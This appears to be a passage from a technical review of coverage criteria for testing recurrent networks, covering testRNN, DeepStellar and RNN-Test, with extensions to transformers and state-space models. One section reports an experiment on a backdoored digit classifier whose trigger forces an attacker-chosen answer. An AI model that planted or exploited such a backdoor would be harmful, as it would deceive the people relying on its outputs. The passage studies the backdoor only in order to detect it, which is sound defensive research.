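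They also argue that the curves of the three gates together identify the layer's output, so covering them all could amount to complete verification. But the output also depends on the new content that an LSTM adds to its cell state, which is not a gate. If a one-unit LSTM has gate weights and biases of zero, every gate is always 0.5, so even perfect coverage of the gates would not distinguish the inputs 1 and −1. These inputs can still produce opposite new content, and therefore opposite hidden states.

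The examples of ideal settings, the thresholds and the set of symbols, omit the most important setting, the quantity each criterion measures. In the experiments, boundary coverage used the forget gate, step-wise coverage used changes in the hidden state's two sums, and temporal coverage used the absolute value of their total, $|\xi_t^{+} + \xi_t^{-}|$.

### Temporal coverage against boundary and step-wise coverage

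Temporal coverage of the hidden state does not directly constrain the forget gate. Suppose the first value of each input controls only the output gate and the second controls only the forget gate. Tests that vary only the first value can move the hidden state up and down through all the patterns while the forget gate stays constant and below its threshold. These tests satisfy temporal coverage but achieve 0% boundary coverage.

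The claim still fails when both criteria use the forget gate. Suppose the mean forget gate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in training. The highest of the three symbols then begins at about 0.59. Tests that hold the value at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 during each segment produce all 243 patterns but never reach the boundary threshold of 0.8.

Temporal coverage subsumes boundary coverage if it uses the same quantity, assigns one symbol to each time step, and the top symbol's range starts exactly at the boundary threshold. Covering every required pattern then puts the top symbol at each step at least once, which meets that step's boundary requirement. Two symbols are enough, but with the 21 steps used for the digits, tests would have to cover $2^{21}$ patterns, or about 2.1 million, to guarantee just 21 boundary requirements.

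Even these settings do not make the claim true under Huang and colleagues' definition, which is rate dominance. Every test produces some pattern, so temporal coverage is above zero after one test. If that test never reaches the threshold, boundary coverage is still zero. The claim can hold only if the threshold is so low that every test reaches it at least once.

This also happened in the experiments. Tests generated from a single category of seeds had the following rates:

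| Network | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 43% | 38% |
| Film reviews | 23% | 45% | 24% |
| Lipophilicity | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Video of human actions | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Temporal coverage is the highest of the three on the last two networks, but under the claimed ranking it should never exceed either of the others.

The claim about step-wise coverage fails for similar reasons. If the positive sum goes from 1 to 4 and the negative sum from −1 to −4, the step-wise change is 6, but the combined sum used for temporal coverage stays at zero.

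Measuring one sum for both criteria does not help while each symbol covers several steps. Using values in standard deviations from the mean, let every segment of four steps follow one of these sequences:

- 0, −1, −1, 0 for symbol a
- 0, 0, 0, 0 for symbol b
- 0, 1, 1, 0 for symbol c

The averages are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which give the intended symbols. Since every segment starts and ends at zero, a network that can follow these sequences can combine them into all 243 patterns without changing by more than one standard deviation in a step. If changes in training ranged from zero to two standard deviations, the step-wise threshold of 0.6 would require a change of 1.2 standard deviations, so step-wise coverage would be 0%.

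For this claim to hold, temporal coverage must use one symbol per step, and the gap between its lowest and highest symbols must be at least as large as the required change. The coverage must also start one step earlier, because the change at the first step depends on the previous value. Then, for each step, a pattern that goes from the lowest symbol to the highest at that step meets the step-wise requirement there, if such a pattern is feasible. With three symbols, 22 steps give about 31 billion patterns.

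Huang and colleagues are right that boundary and step-wise coverage are incomparable. A value that jumps to its maximum and stays there meets every later boundary requirement but no later step-wise requirements. A value that alternates between 0 and 0.7 of its range can make a large change at every step without reaching the boundary threshold of 0.8.

### Temporal coverage against neuron coverage and MC/DC

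A test suite can satisfy temporal coverage of a sum without activating every unit. Suppose a layer has two units, and the second is always slightly negative in the tests. The first unit can still move the sum through every pattern, so the suite can satisfy temporal coverage but reach only 50% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero.

Measuring each unit separately and placing the top symbol above the activation threshold fixes this. Averaging over segments still works, because an average can exceed the threshold only if at least one of the averaged values does. A layer of 128 units then has 128 × 243 = 31,104 patterns. If neuron coverage counted every step separately, temporal coverage would again need one symbol per step.

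A suite that satisfies RNN-Test's cell state coverage also activates every hidden unit at a threshold of zero, because every cell value reaches the top section, where it is positive, and the matching hidden value has the same sign. The suite may not activate every hidden unit at a threshold of 0.5, because the output gate can turn a large cell value into a small hidden value. RNN-Test's hidden state coverage subsumes top-k neuron coverage over the same steps, because the largest unit is always among the k largest.

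Full temporal coverage does not guarantee MC/DC coverage between time steps, although Huang and colleagues argue that MC/DC is weaker because temporal coverage encourages the exploration of relations between steps. Temporal coverage records patterns in individual runs, but MC/DC compares pairs of runs, and under the definition constructed earlier, both runs in a pair must have the same current input. If inputs are continuous, a tester can alter each test very slightly so that no input value repeats, without changing any pattern that lies clear of the borders. Temporal coverage then stays at 100%, while MC/DC coverage is zero.

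Allowing small differences between the runs would remove that counterexample, but the two-unit layer would still be a counterexample. A unit that is negative in every test never changes sign, so no MC/DC requirement that involves it can be met. To guarantee MC/DC, temporal coverage would have to record all units and inputs together. With only two symbols for each of 128 units, there would be $2^{128}$ combinations at every step.

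### Boundary and step-wise coverage against DeepStellar's criteria

Boundary coverage does not subsume state coverage, because tests can satisfy it using only extreme values. For example, a summary might range from 0 to 1 and be divided into five equal intervals, all of which training visited. A test that holds the summary at 1 throughout and another that holds it at 0 together meet every upper and lower boundary requirement, but they visit only two of the five intervals.

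The claim holds if the abstract states are just the lower and upper halves of the same summary, and boundary coverage has a threshold in each half. The published settings meet neither condition.

Step-wise coverage does not subsume transition coverage either. A test that alternates between 0 and 1 makes a large change at every step but covers only two transitions, from the first interval to the last and back. If training also included, for each of the five intervals, a step that stayed in that interval, the model has at least seven transitions and the test covers at most 29% of them.

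Making this claim true would take more than a different threshold. With two states, a change of more than half the range always moves the network from one to the other. But the tester would also have to exclude transitions from a state to itself, and require large rises and large falls separately. Without separate requirements for rises and falls, different tests could meet the requirements for different steps with rises alone.

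The reverse relation also fails in both cases, because a test suite can visit every state and take every transition at some point without producing an extreme value or a large change at each step.

Huang and colleagues compared the two tools on a digit classifier. Each tool generated 100,000 tests from 100 seed images, and the researchers measured the resulting suites on both sets of criteria:

| How the tool chose tests | Basic state | Basic transition | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
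|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN, random changes | 78% | 63% | 57% | 67% | 70% |
| testRNN, targeted search | 78% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepStellar, guided by states | 80% | 32% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| DeepStellar, guided by transitions | 82% | 63% | 10% | 24% | 20% |

The suite in the second row satisfies all three testRNN criteria but misses 22% of the states and 36% of the transitions. So with these settings, none of the three criteria subsumes state or transition coverage.

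The researchers nevertheless conclude that the results confirm their ranking, because testRNN's suites score well on DeepStellar's criteria while DeepStellar's suites score poorly on testRNN's. That difference shows that high state coverage does not bring high boundary coverage, but this would also be true if the two criteria were incomparable. The first two rows are more informative, because the targeted search raised boundary coverage by 43 percentage points without raising state coverage.

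Huang and colleagues suggest that some of DeepStellar's requirements may be infeasible. But the requirements all come from training runs, so the unmet ones are more likely due to the search, which made only small changes to 100 seed images.

Temporal coverage would subsume both of DeepStellar's criteria if it used the abstract states as its symbols, with one symbol for every step of the input. If it counted only the patterns recorded in training, it would measure coverage of complete state sequences, and the rule for longer sequences would apply. The 60,000 training images could then produce up to 60,000 patterns, each 28 steps long.

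### The relations in one table

"Stronger" in this table means that the first criterion subsumes the second. Rate dominance needs further conditions.

| Pair of criteria | Relation | Conditions | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign, neuron | First is stronger | Threshold of zero, at least two hidden layers, all pairs count | Every hidden neuron must change sign |
| Sign-value, multisection | Stronger only as a set of criteria | A separate $g$ for each section, decision neurons only | Two tests fill at most two sections |
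| Safety, sign-sign | First is stronger | Only feasible pairs count | Sign-sign depends only on signs; fails if an infeasible pair counts |
| Cell state, neuron | First is stronger | LSTM, threshold of zero | Cell and hidden values have the same sign |
| Hidden state, top-k neuron | First is stronger | Same units and steps | The largest unit is among the k largest |
| Finer partition, coarser partition | First is stronger | Each fine state lies in one coarse state, same training runs | A visit to a fine state is a visit to the coarse one |
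| Longer sequences, shorter sequences | First is stronger | Every short sequence is part of a required longer one | The longer sequence contains the shorter |
| Basic transition, basic state | First is stronger | Every state belongs to a transition | A transition visits both its ends |
| Weighted, basic | Equivalent | All weights are positive | Any omission lowers both scores |
| Boundary within n + 1 steps, within n steps | First is stronger | Same grid | The larger region contains the smaller |
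| n-step boundary, basic state | Incomparable | Only feasible boxes count | Training runs never leave the model; one large step can skip states |
| Temporal, boundary | Incomparable as published | First is stronger with the same quantity, one symbol per step and matching borders | Patterns of the hidden state with a constant forget gate |
| Temporal, step-wise | Incomparable as published | First is stronger with the same quantity, one symbol per step, a wide enough gap and feasible jumps | Gradual changes produce every pattern |
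| Temporal, neuron | Incomparable as published | First is stronger if it measures each unit and its top symbol lies above the threshold | One unit produces every pattern while another stays inactive |
| Temporal, MC/DC between steps | Incomparable | No practical settings rescue the claim | No two runs share an input |
| Boundary, step-wise | Incomparable | Published thresholds | A constant high value; large changes below the boundary |
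| Boundary, basic state | Incomparable as published | First is stronger with two states, the same summary and a threshold in each half | Extremes visit 2 of 5 intervals; measured suite with 100% and 78% |
| Step-wise, basic transition | Incomparable as published | First is stronger with two states, no self-transitions and separate rises and falls | Alternation takes two transitions; measured suite with 100% and 64% |

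## Do tests chosen by these criteria find more faults?

Coverage-guided searches have usually found more adversarial examples in recurrent networks than random testing, but the advantage ranges from 3% more to about 40 times as many. Higher coverage did not reliably go with more adversarial examples. In DeepStellar's experiment, state coverage led to twice as many as transition coverage, although it is the weaker criterion. The tools' developers ran these experiments themselves, mostly on small networks, and nearly always counted adversarial examples instead of faults that engineers have encountered in practice.

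### Guided search against random testing

Du and colleagues compared four testing strategies on two digit classifiers, an LSTM and a GRU. They started from 100 images that both networks classified correctly, ran each strategy for six hours, and averaged the results of five runs. Their tool, DeepStellar, picks an image, applies a change meant to keep the digit recognisable, and runs the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the new image, it counts as an adversarial example. Otherwise, DeepStellar keeps the image if it adds coverage, and may alter it again.

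One strategy kept images that led the network to new abstract states, and another kept images that triggered new transitions. The baselines were random testing and DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues designed to raise neuron coverage on an unrolled network.

| Strategy | LSTM: state coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial examples | GRU: state coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial examples |
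|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

Transition coverage subsumes state coverage, but subsumption doesn't guarantee better fault detection. Here, state coverage did better on both networks. Neither coverage rate predicts the number of adversarial examples. On the LSTM, the two guided strategies reached the same state coverage, yet one found twice as many adversarial examples as the other. The state-guided strategy found 39 times as many adversarial examples as random testing, despite lower transition coverage.

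The way DeepStellar records coverage may explain part of this mismatch. The published algorithm puts failing tests in a separate set and updates coverage only with the passing tests it keeps. If the reported rates follow the same rule, they exclude the failing tests.

The paper's abstract reports a threefold gain over random testing. That fits the GRU, where state guidance found 3.5 times as many adversarial examples, but not the LSTM, where it found 39 times as many. The difference comes mainly from random testing, which found nine times as many adversarial examples on the GRU as on the LSTM, although the two networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images (98.61% and 98.66%). Du and colleagues do not explain why random testing found so few on the LSTM, and the 39-fold advantage depends on that result.

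They also do not report how many images each strategy tried in six hours, so one strategy may have found more because it ran more tests. Guided search alters images it has already altered, so the changes can add up. If random testing always returned to the original 100 images, its tests would have stayed closer to them and been easier to classify.

Huang and colleagues later reran DeepStellar, using code and settings that its developers had shared, and gave every strategy the same number of tests. On their own digit classifier, 100,000 tests from 100 seed images produced the following:

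| Tool and strategy | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| DeepStellar, guided by states | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, guided by transitions | 1,661 |
| testRNN, random changes | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted search | 1,830 |

In this rerun, transition guidance found slightly more failures than state guidance, and testRNN's random changes found more than either. The best strategy found only 15% more than the worst. The ranking from the first experiment did not hold under the new conditions, perhaps because each strategy had the same number of tests, though the network and the rule for counting a failure may also have mattered. The rerun is a useful outside check on DeepStellar, but not an independent replication, because it comes from the developers of a competing tool.

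### What a large rise in coverage brought

testRNN's targeted search offers a more direct test of whether coverage helps, because the researchers compared it with random changes to the same kinds of input. Both methods started from 200 seeds. They produced 10,000 tests for each network, or 2,000 for the lipophilicity model, and the results are averages of five runs.

| Network | Boundary coverage: random | Targeted | Adversarial examples: random | Targeted | Seeds that led to one: random | Targeted |
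|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 57% | 100% | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 84% | 100% | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 |
| Lipophilicity | 95% | 100% | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 |
| Video of human actions | 82% | 100% | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 |

On the digits, boundary coverage rose by 43 percentage points and step-wise coverage by 48, but the number of adversarial examples rose by only 18, or 8%. That gain could be partly chance. If all the tests were independent, the standard error of the difference, averaged over five runs, would be about 10. Many tests are altered copies of the same image, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

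The last two columns support the targeted search more strongly. On the digits, it found adversarial examples from 32 seeds, compared with 18 for random changes. The number of seeds matters more than the total number of adversarial examples, because ten altered copies of one image may all expose the same weakness.

However, the targeted search also made larger changes. The average distance between an adversarial example and its seed rose from 1.18 to 1.50 on the digits and from 1.03 to 1.25 on the videos. Larger changes are more likely to cause errors whether or not they raise coverage. On the film reviews the average change became smaller, so the size of the changes does not explain the result there.

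In Huang and colleagues' oracle, a digit test can count as failed only at a distance of 0.01 or less, far below the average distance of 1.18. The two figures must be on different scales, but the paper does not explain how to convert between them.

### The effect of the search method

RNN-Test reports a much larger advantage over testRNN, but the comparison says little about their coverage criteria. Guo and colleagues ran RNN-Test on 500 digit images and copied testRNN's figures from an early version of its paper:

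| Method | Tests | Adversarial examples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN, random changes | 2,000 | 26 | 1.3% |
| testRNN, targeted search | 2,000 | 63 | 3.15% |
| RNN-Test with cell state coverage | 500 | 279 | 55.8% |
| RNN-Test with hidden state coverage | 500 | 348 | 69.6% |

These rates have different denominators. RNN-Test moves to the next image as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so its rate is the share of original images for which it found one. testRNN's rate is the share of all altered copies that were adversarial. Even if each of testRNN's 63 adversarial examples came from a different original image, they would cover only 12.6% of the 500 images, so RNN-Test's rate would still be much higher.

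But RNN-Test uses gradients to find the change that would disturb the network most, while testRNN adds random noise to images. The tools also ran on different networks, because one was built on TensorFlow and the other on Keras. The result mainly confirms that gradients are an efficient way to find adversarial examples.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of coverage alone by removing the part of RNN-Test that looks for adversarial examples directly, so that only coverage guided the changes to the inputs. They used 25 sentences for a language model, 160 sentences for a spelling corrector and 20 recordings for a speech recogniser. The language-model row gives the share of inputs for which the method produced a changed version, and the other rows give the share of changed inputs that made the output worse.

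| Model | Neuron coverage | Hidden state coverage | Cell state coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0% | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 73.6% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Speech recogniser | 10% | 40% | 55% |

Neuron coverage was a weak baseline on the language model because four inputs covered all 20 of the neurons it counted, leaving none for further tests to target. On the speech recogniser, the difference between 10% and 55% is nine recordings.

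The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers added coverage guidance to FGSM, a standard gradient attack. FGSM's success rate on the speech recogniser was 90% both without coverage guidance and with each of the three criteria. On the spelling corrector, cell state coverage lowered the success rate from 73.6% to 70.8%. On the language model, the share of inputs for which FGSM produced a changed version rose from 95.8% to 97.7% with hidden state coverage, 98.7% with neuron coverage and 100% with cell state coverage.

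Guo and colleagues also checked whether coverage rates correlated with how badly the tests affected the networks. They found weak positive correlations and some negative ones, but did not publish the values. When different methods used the same number of inputs, their coverage rates usually differed by less than five percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend using coverage to guide a search, but judging the search by its effect on the network's performance.

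### Coverage and suite size

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and to find more faults. If each test has a probability $p$ of failing, a suite of $n$ tests produces $np$ failures on average. Coverage also rises with $n$, so coverage and the number of failures will be correlated across suites of different sizes even if higher coverage does not itself help find faults.

Many studies do not resolve this problem. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list nine studies that added error-revealing inputs to a test suite and measured how coverage changed. Only five kept the suite the same size while raising the share of such inputs.

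One of DeepStellar's speech experiments does control for test-set size. Du and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 recordings, then added either 1,100 lightly altered recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones. Each adversarial recording made the network transcribe one of 11 chosen commands. As before, $k$ is the number of dimensions kept and $m$ is the number of intervals along each.

| Grid (k, m) and criterion | Original 100 | With lightly altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
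|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10), state | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (3, 10), transition | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| (6, 10), state | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6, 10), transition | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| (6, 20), state | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| (6, 20), transition | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Throughout the table, the lightly altered recordings raised state coverage by at least 45% as much as the adversarial ones did. On the coarsest grid, they raised it slightly more. A tester who tried only adversarial recordings could have mistaken the effect of a larger test suite for sensitivity to errors.

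The changed transcripts may explain the remaining difference. When the network transcribes a recording as a command, its hidden state probably resembles the states a genuine recording of that command would produce. Correctly transcribed recordings of the 11 commands might therefore raise coverage in the same way. Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial recordings gave higher coverage because their transcripts contained more errors.

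### Are covered regions more error-prone?

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih created 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each by rotating and zooming images or by changing the speed, pitch and noise of spoken commands. For each criterion, they compared the network's accuracy on whole suites with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the region the criterion covers, such as final states that no training run had ended in.

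They compared these two sets of accuracies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each criterion had ten trials on different combinations of network and abstraction method, six with digits and four with spoken commands. The table shows how many trials gave a significant difference.

| Criterion | Tool | Significant trials out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
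| Basic transition | DeepStellar | 10 |
| Weighted transition | DeepStellar | 10 |
| State boundary | DeepStellar | 9 |
| Basic state | DeepStellar | 5 |
| Weighted state | DeepStellar | 2 |
| New final state | DeepCover | 10 |
| Basic label and final state | DeepCover | 10 |
| Weighted basic label and final state | DeepCover | 10 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | DeepCover | 9 |
| Basic final state | DeepCover | 6 |
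| Weighted label and final state | DeepCover | 4 |

These results favour transition coverage over state coverage, but a significant difference can mean the network was either more or less accurate in the covered region. The test also never uses a suite's coverage rate, so it cannot support Golshanrad and Faghih's claim to have proved that changes in coverage are related to the network's error rate.

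A more basic problem is that accuracy varies more when it is calculated from fewer inputs. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time everywhere. Its accuracy on suites of 1,000 independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If 100 inputs in each suite reach the covered region, accuracy there has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The largest gap between the two distributions is then about 0.25, and with 1,000 suites a gap of 0.06 is enough for significance. The test would find a significant difference even though the region is no more error-prone than the rest.

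The significant difference the paper reports for new final state coverage on the spoken-command LSTM is also hard to interpret. The criterion has no requirements there, because training runs end in every state of DeepCover's model of the network.

### Can coverage reveal a backdoor?

Huang and colleagues also studied backdoors, a different kind of fault. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network during training, so that a small pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. They trained one normal digit classifier and one with a backdoor. The second was 98.7% accurate on ordinary images but gave the attacker's answer on every image with the trigger.

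They measured the coverage of the training images for one digit, then added either ordinary test images or images with the trigger. The table shows the results for the network with the backdoor. Adding ordinary images did not change any coverage rate.

| Digit | Step-wise coverage: training images | With trigger images | Temporal coverage: training images | With trigger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
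| 0 | 18% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 6 | 18% | 21% | 60% | 63% |
| 9 | 18% | 21% | 27% | 29% |

Boundary coverage did not change for any digit. On the normal network, trigger images had no more effect than ordinary ones. The backdoor therefore affected coverage, but only slightly. The step-wise rates are consistent with 28 requirements, one per image row, so the increases amount to two more requirements met for the digit 0 and one more each for 6 and 9.

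The researchers already had images with the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. The experiment does not test whether a coverage-guided search could find the trigger, and Huang and colleagues say that accurate detection would need more specialised criteria.

### The dispute over what coverage predicts

The recurrent-network experiments are part of a wider dispute that began with feed-forward networks. In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao warned that structural coverage criteria could be misleading. *RNN-Test*, by Guo and colleagues, reports that they found guidance by neuron coverage adds little, because it changes inputs in much the same way as an ordinary adversarial attack. Dong and others reported in the same year, 2019, that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness.

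According to Kim and colleagues, a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and others found that increasing neuron coverage can be counterproductive, because it may produce less natural inputs and may even correlate negatively with fault detection. Golshanrad and Faghih add that the study found no strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and either the realism of the inputs or how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

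Huang and colleagues accept that a criterion need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples. They argue that coverage is meant to produce diverse, natural tests, so that testers find different kinds of fault, including ones that could occur in use. Gradient attacks may find many adversarial examples in a small part of the input space, and correcting the network there would not fix weaknesses elsewhere.

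A 2020 study by Yan and others gives this argument some support. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that retraining on examples from coverage-guided testing made networks more robust, but not necessarily against gradient attacks. Retraining on examples from gradient attacks likewise did not protect networks against coverage-guided ones. The two methods therefore seem to find partly different weaknesses.

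To measure diversity directly, Huang and colleagues compared the directions in which adversarial examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ differ from their seed $x_0$:

$$\mathrm{Diversity} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(x_i - x_0,\; x_j - x_0)$$

The score is −1 if all the changes point in the same direction. The paper gives its upper limit as 1, but the score cannot exceed 0, because the formula negates a sum that equals the squared length of a vector. For two seed images, testRNN scored −0.28 and −0.29, DeepStellar −0.47 and −0.44, and a gradient attack −0.60 and −0.56. testRNN's examples were also closest to the seeds.

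This comparison doesn't show that coverage caused the greater diversity. Independent random changes to 784 pixels, such as testRNN's noise, point in nearly unrelated directions. A large set of such changes would score close to 0 without any coverage guidance. The published comparison leaves out testRNN's own random method, so it can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the criteria.

Diversity also has no agreed definition. The designers of Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on the variance of neuron outputs, assumed that thousands of noisy copies of 100 images must be less diverse than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing how neuron activations were distributed in each set. When the 100 images were chosen to represent different clusters of activations, the copies' distribution was very close to that of the full test set, but when the images came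 from a single cluster, the difference was about 140 times as large. Whether noisy copies count as diverse therefore depends on the original images and on the measure.

In their 2025 survey of 89 studies, Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not agree on how to evaluate coverage criteria. They list 36 studies that measured the number or share of error-revealing inputs a test generator produced, but only eight that checked what coverage guidance itself contributed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and LeNet alone appears in 50 studies. Recurrent networks have received comparatively little attention.

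### Adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults

Researchers use adversarial examples because they are easy to produce and count, but the count can overstate the number of distinct weaknesses. DeepStellar's 87,596 adversarial examples came from 100 images, an average of about 876 per image. If the network misreads one unusual image of a 7 whenever it is slightly rotated, hundreds of rotated copies may reflect a single weakness.

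The way failures are counted can change which network looks more robust. Huang and colleagues tested two film-review networks until both reached 75% temporal coverage. The first failed on 3.9% of 5,841 tests and the second on 4.7% of 1,575, so the first looks more robust by failure rate. But the failures came from 138 different reviews for the first network and 68 for the second, which suggests that the second is more robust. Part of that difference may be because the first network needed more tests.

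For networks that produce text, it can be unclear whether a test has failed. RNN-Test counts a test as a failure by a language model if it raises perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. In one example, the tool replaced the last word of "no it was n't black Monday" with a dollar sign, and perplexity rose from 260 to 514. A good language model should assign the second version a lower probability, so the increase may be correct behaviour rather than a fault.

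Adversarial examples also do not include mistakes on unaltered inputs. DeepStellar's digit LSTM misclassifies 134 of the 10,000 standard test images. The guided-search experiments started from images the networks classified correctly, so they do not show whether high-coverage suites are better at finding such errors. Kim and colleagues note that developers also count coding errors and badly chosen training settings as faults.

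Kim and colleagues' 2026 critique of Neural Coverage shows how much the choice of fault can matter. The measure's designers had evaluated criteria by whether they ranked test sets in an expected order: successful adversarial examples highest, then ordinary test images, then images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues object that this treats coverage and fault detection as the same thing. A set of unusual inputs may find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested.

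Kim and colleagues checked the second part of the expected order with 101 mutants, which are copies of an image classifier with artificial faults based on common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 mutants, and the weakly altered images detected 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the assumption that the altered images must be worse at finding faults. They suggest that the alterations helped by moving the images closer to the boundaries between classes.

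The critique also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total Neural Coverage score, although the score was intended to describe the whole network.

Besides evaluation on real or artificial faults, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing nested test sets, each containing all the tests in the one before. The larger set can never be worse at finding faults, so the order is reliable, but the comparison does not remove the effect of suite size. Removing it would require comparing suites that differ in coverage but are equal in size and made from the same seeds with the same kinds of alteration.

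Such an experiment on a recurrent network could include faults in its memory. For example, a programmer might forget to reset the hidden state between two users' inputs. The network would process each input correctly on its own, so altering a single image or sentence would not reveal the mistake. A test would have to run two sequences in a row and check whether the first changed the answer to the second.

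## Do state and transition coverage carry over to transformers, state-space models and agents?

State and transition coverage carry over almost unchanged to state-space models, which keep a state of fixed size, but there appears to be no published criterion or experiment for these models. A transformer's memory grows with every token, so testers must summarize it before applying these criteria. Published criteria for transformers count neurons, attention values or levels of uncertainty, not transitions. Researchers have applied state and transition coverage more directly to agents, by counting situations, actions and tool calls.

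| Model | What one step passes to the next | Size | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Hidden state, and cell state in an LSTM | Fixed | States, transitions, gates, patterns over time |
| State-space model | One state per layer | Fixed | Apparently none |
| Transformer | Keys and values of all earlier tokens | Grows | Neurons, attention, uncertainty |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | State of the environment, and any memory in the agent's network | Depends on the task | Environment states, actions, neurons |
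| Language-model agent | Conversation, tool results, and which agent is in charge | Grows | Agents, tools, delegations, call sequences |

### State-space models

A state-space model updates its state with a linear recurrence, in the simplest case

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

In Mamba, a family of state-space models, the multipliers also depend on the current input. A tester can still record $h_t$ at each token and apply DeepStellar's method to the recorded vectors.

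Recording the states is practical. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) records the states of three generations of Mamba at each position in more than 500 prompts, to study what information they hold. For Mamba-3, fast and reference computations of the recurrence agreed only to within 0.002 to 0.004. A difference that small could still move a value across the border between two abstract states, so testers comparing coverage rates should use the same software as well as the same grid.

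A linear recurrence also makes some infeasible transitions easy to find. Suppose $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, with inputs between −1 and 1. The state stays between −2 and 2, a range that a tester might divide into four intervals of width 1. From a state between 1 and 2, the next state must lie between −0.5 and 2, so the network cannot move to the lowest interval. Repeating this calculation for the other intervals shows that four of the 16 possible transitions are infeasible in total.

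In a model with several layers, this calculation may allow inputs that the layer below never produces. It can therefore treat some infeasible transitions as feasible, but it never rules out a feasible one. Mamba's input-dependent multipliers make the calculation harder.

### Summaries of a transformer's memory

A transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token in each layer. It compares the current query $q$ with the keys $k$ and uses the results to weight the values $v$:

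$$\mathrm{Attention}(q,k,v) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)v,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. When it generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. After ten tokens there are ten pairs per attention head, and after eleven there are eleven, so the complete memory never returns to an earlier state as the text grows.

A tester can get fixed-size vectors by recording one layer's activation for each token. But two texts may produce almost the same activation at the current token while their stored keys and values differ, so the same next token can lead to different activations. DeepStellar has a similar problem when it leaves out an LSTM's cell state, but in a transformer the omitted part grows with the text.

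*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests such summaries on transformers whose data came from hidden Markov models, random processes with known states and transition probabilities. One test replaces an activation with another from either the same abstract state or a different one. If the network's predictions depend on these states, a replacement from the same state should disturb them less. When the true states were hard to infer from the data, this difference disappeared, and so did the advantage in predicting transitions. According to the paper, interpreting the whole transformer computation as a Markov chain is unsupported. Testers can still count transitions between abstract states in real runs, but they cannot assume that the current state is enough to predict the next one.

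In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Markov models of three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For Llama-7b, the outputs of all 32 blocks give 131,072 numbers per token. They reduced these with PCA and divided the result into a grid or clusters. They also tried grouping two or three successive tokens into one state, which restores a little of the missing context.

They used the models to detect false answers, faulty code and unusual or adversarial inputs. Depending on the task, between 20% and 64% of the 180 settings gave significantly different transition probabilities for normal and abnormal cases. Among those settings, the average area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 (0.5 is no better than guessing). The best single result was 0.90, on code generation. Many ways of dividing the activations therefore produce states with little connection to errors.

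*LUNA* also reports a measure called coverage, but this measure counts states and transitions that occur in the test data and are missing from the abstract model, so it evaluates the abstract model rather than the tests.

### How much of the grid could a test set reach?

With $k$ dimensions and $m$ intervals along each, a grid has $m^k$ possible states and $m^{2k}$ possible transitions, including those from a state to itself. A test set of $N$ texts with $L$ tokens each can visit at most $NL$ states and make at most $N(L-1)$ transitions. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed

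$$\frac{NL}{m^k} \text{ for states} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{N(L-1)}{m^{2k}} \text{ for transitions},$$

or 100% if the fraction is larger than 1.

The largest adversarial dataset in the *LUNA* experiments has 11,484 texts. If each had 100 tokens, the limits for some of the study's grids and its largest number of clusters would be:

| Division | Possible states | Possible transitions | Highest state coverage | Highest transition coverage |
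|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3, m = 5 | 125 | 15,625 | 100% | 100% |
| k = 3, m = 15 | 3,375 | 11.4 million | 100% | 10% |
| k = 5, m = 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 100% | 0.011% |
| k = 10, m = 15 | 577 billion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.0002% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶% |
| 600 clusters | 600 | 360,000 | 100% | 100% |

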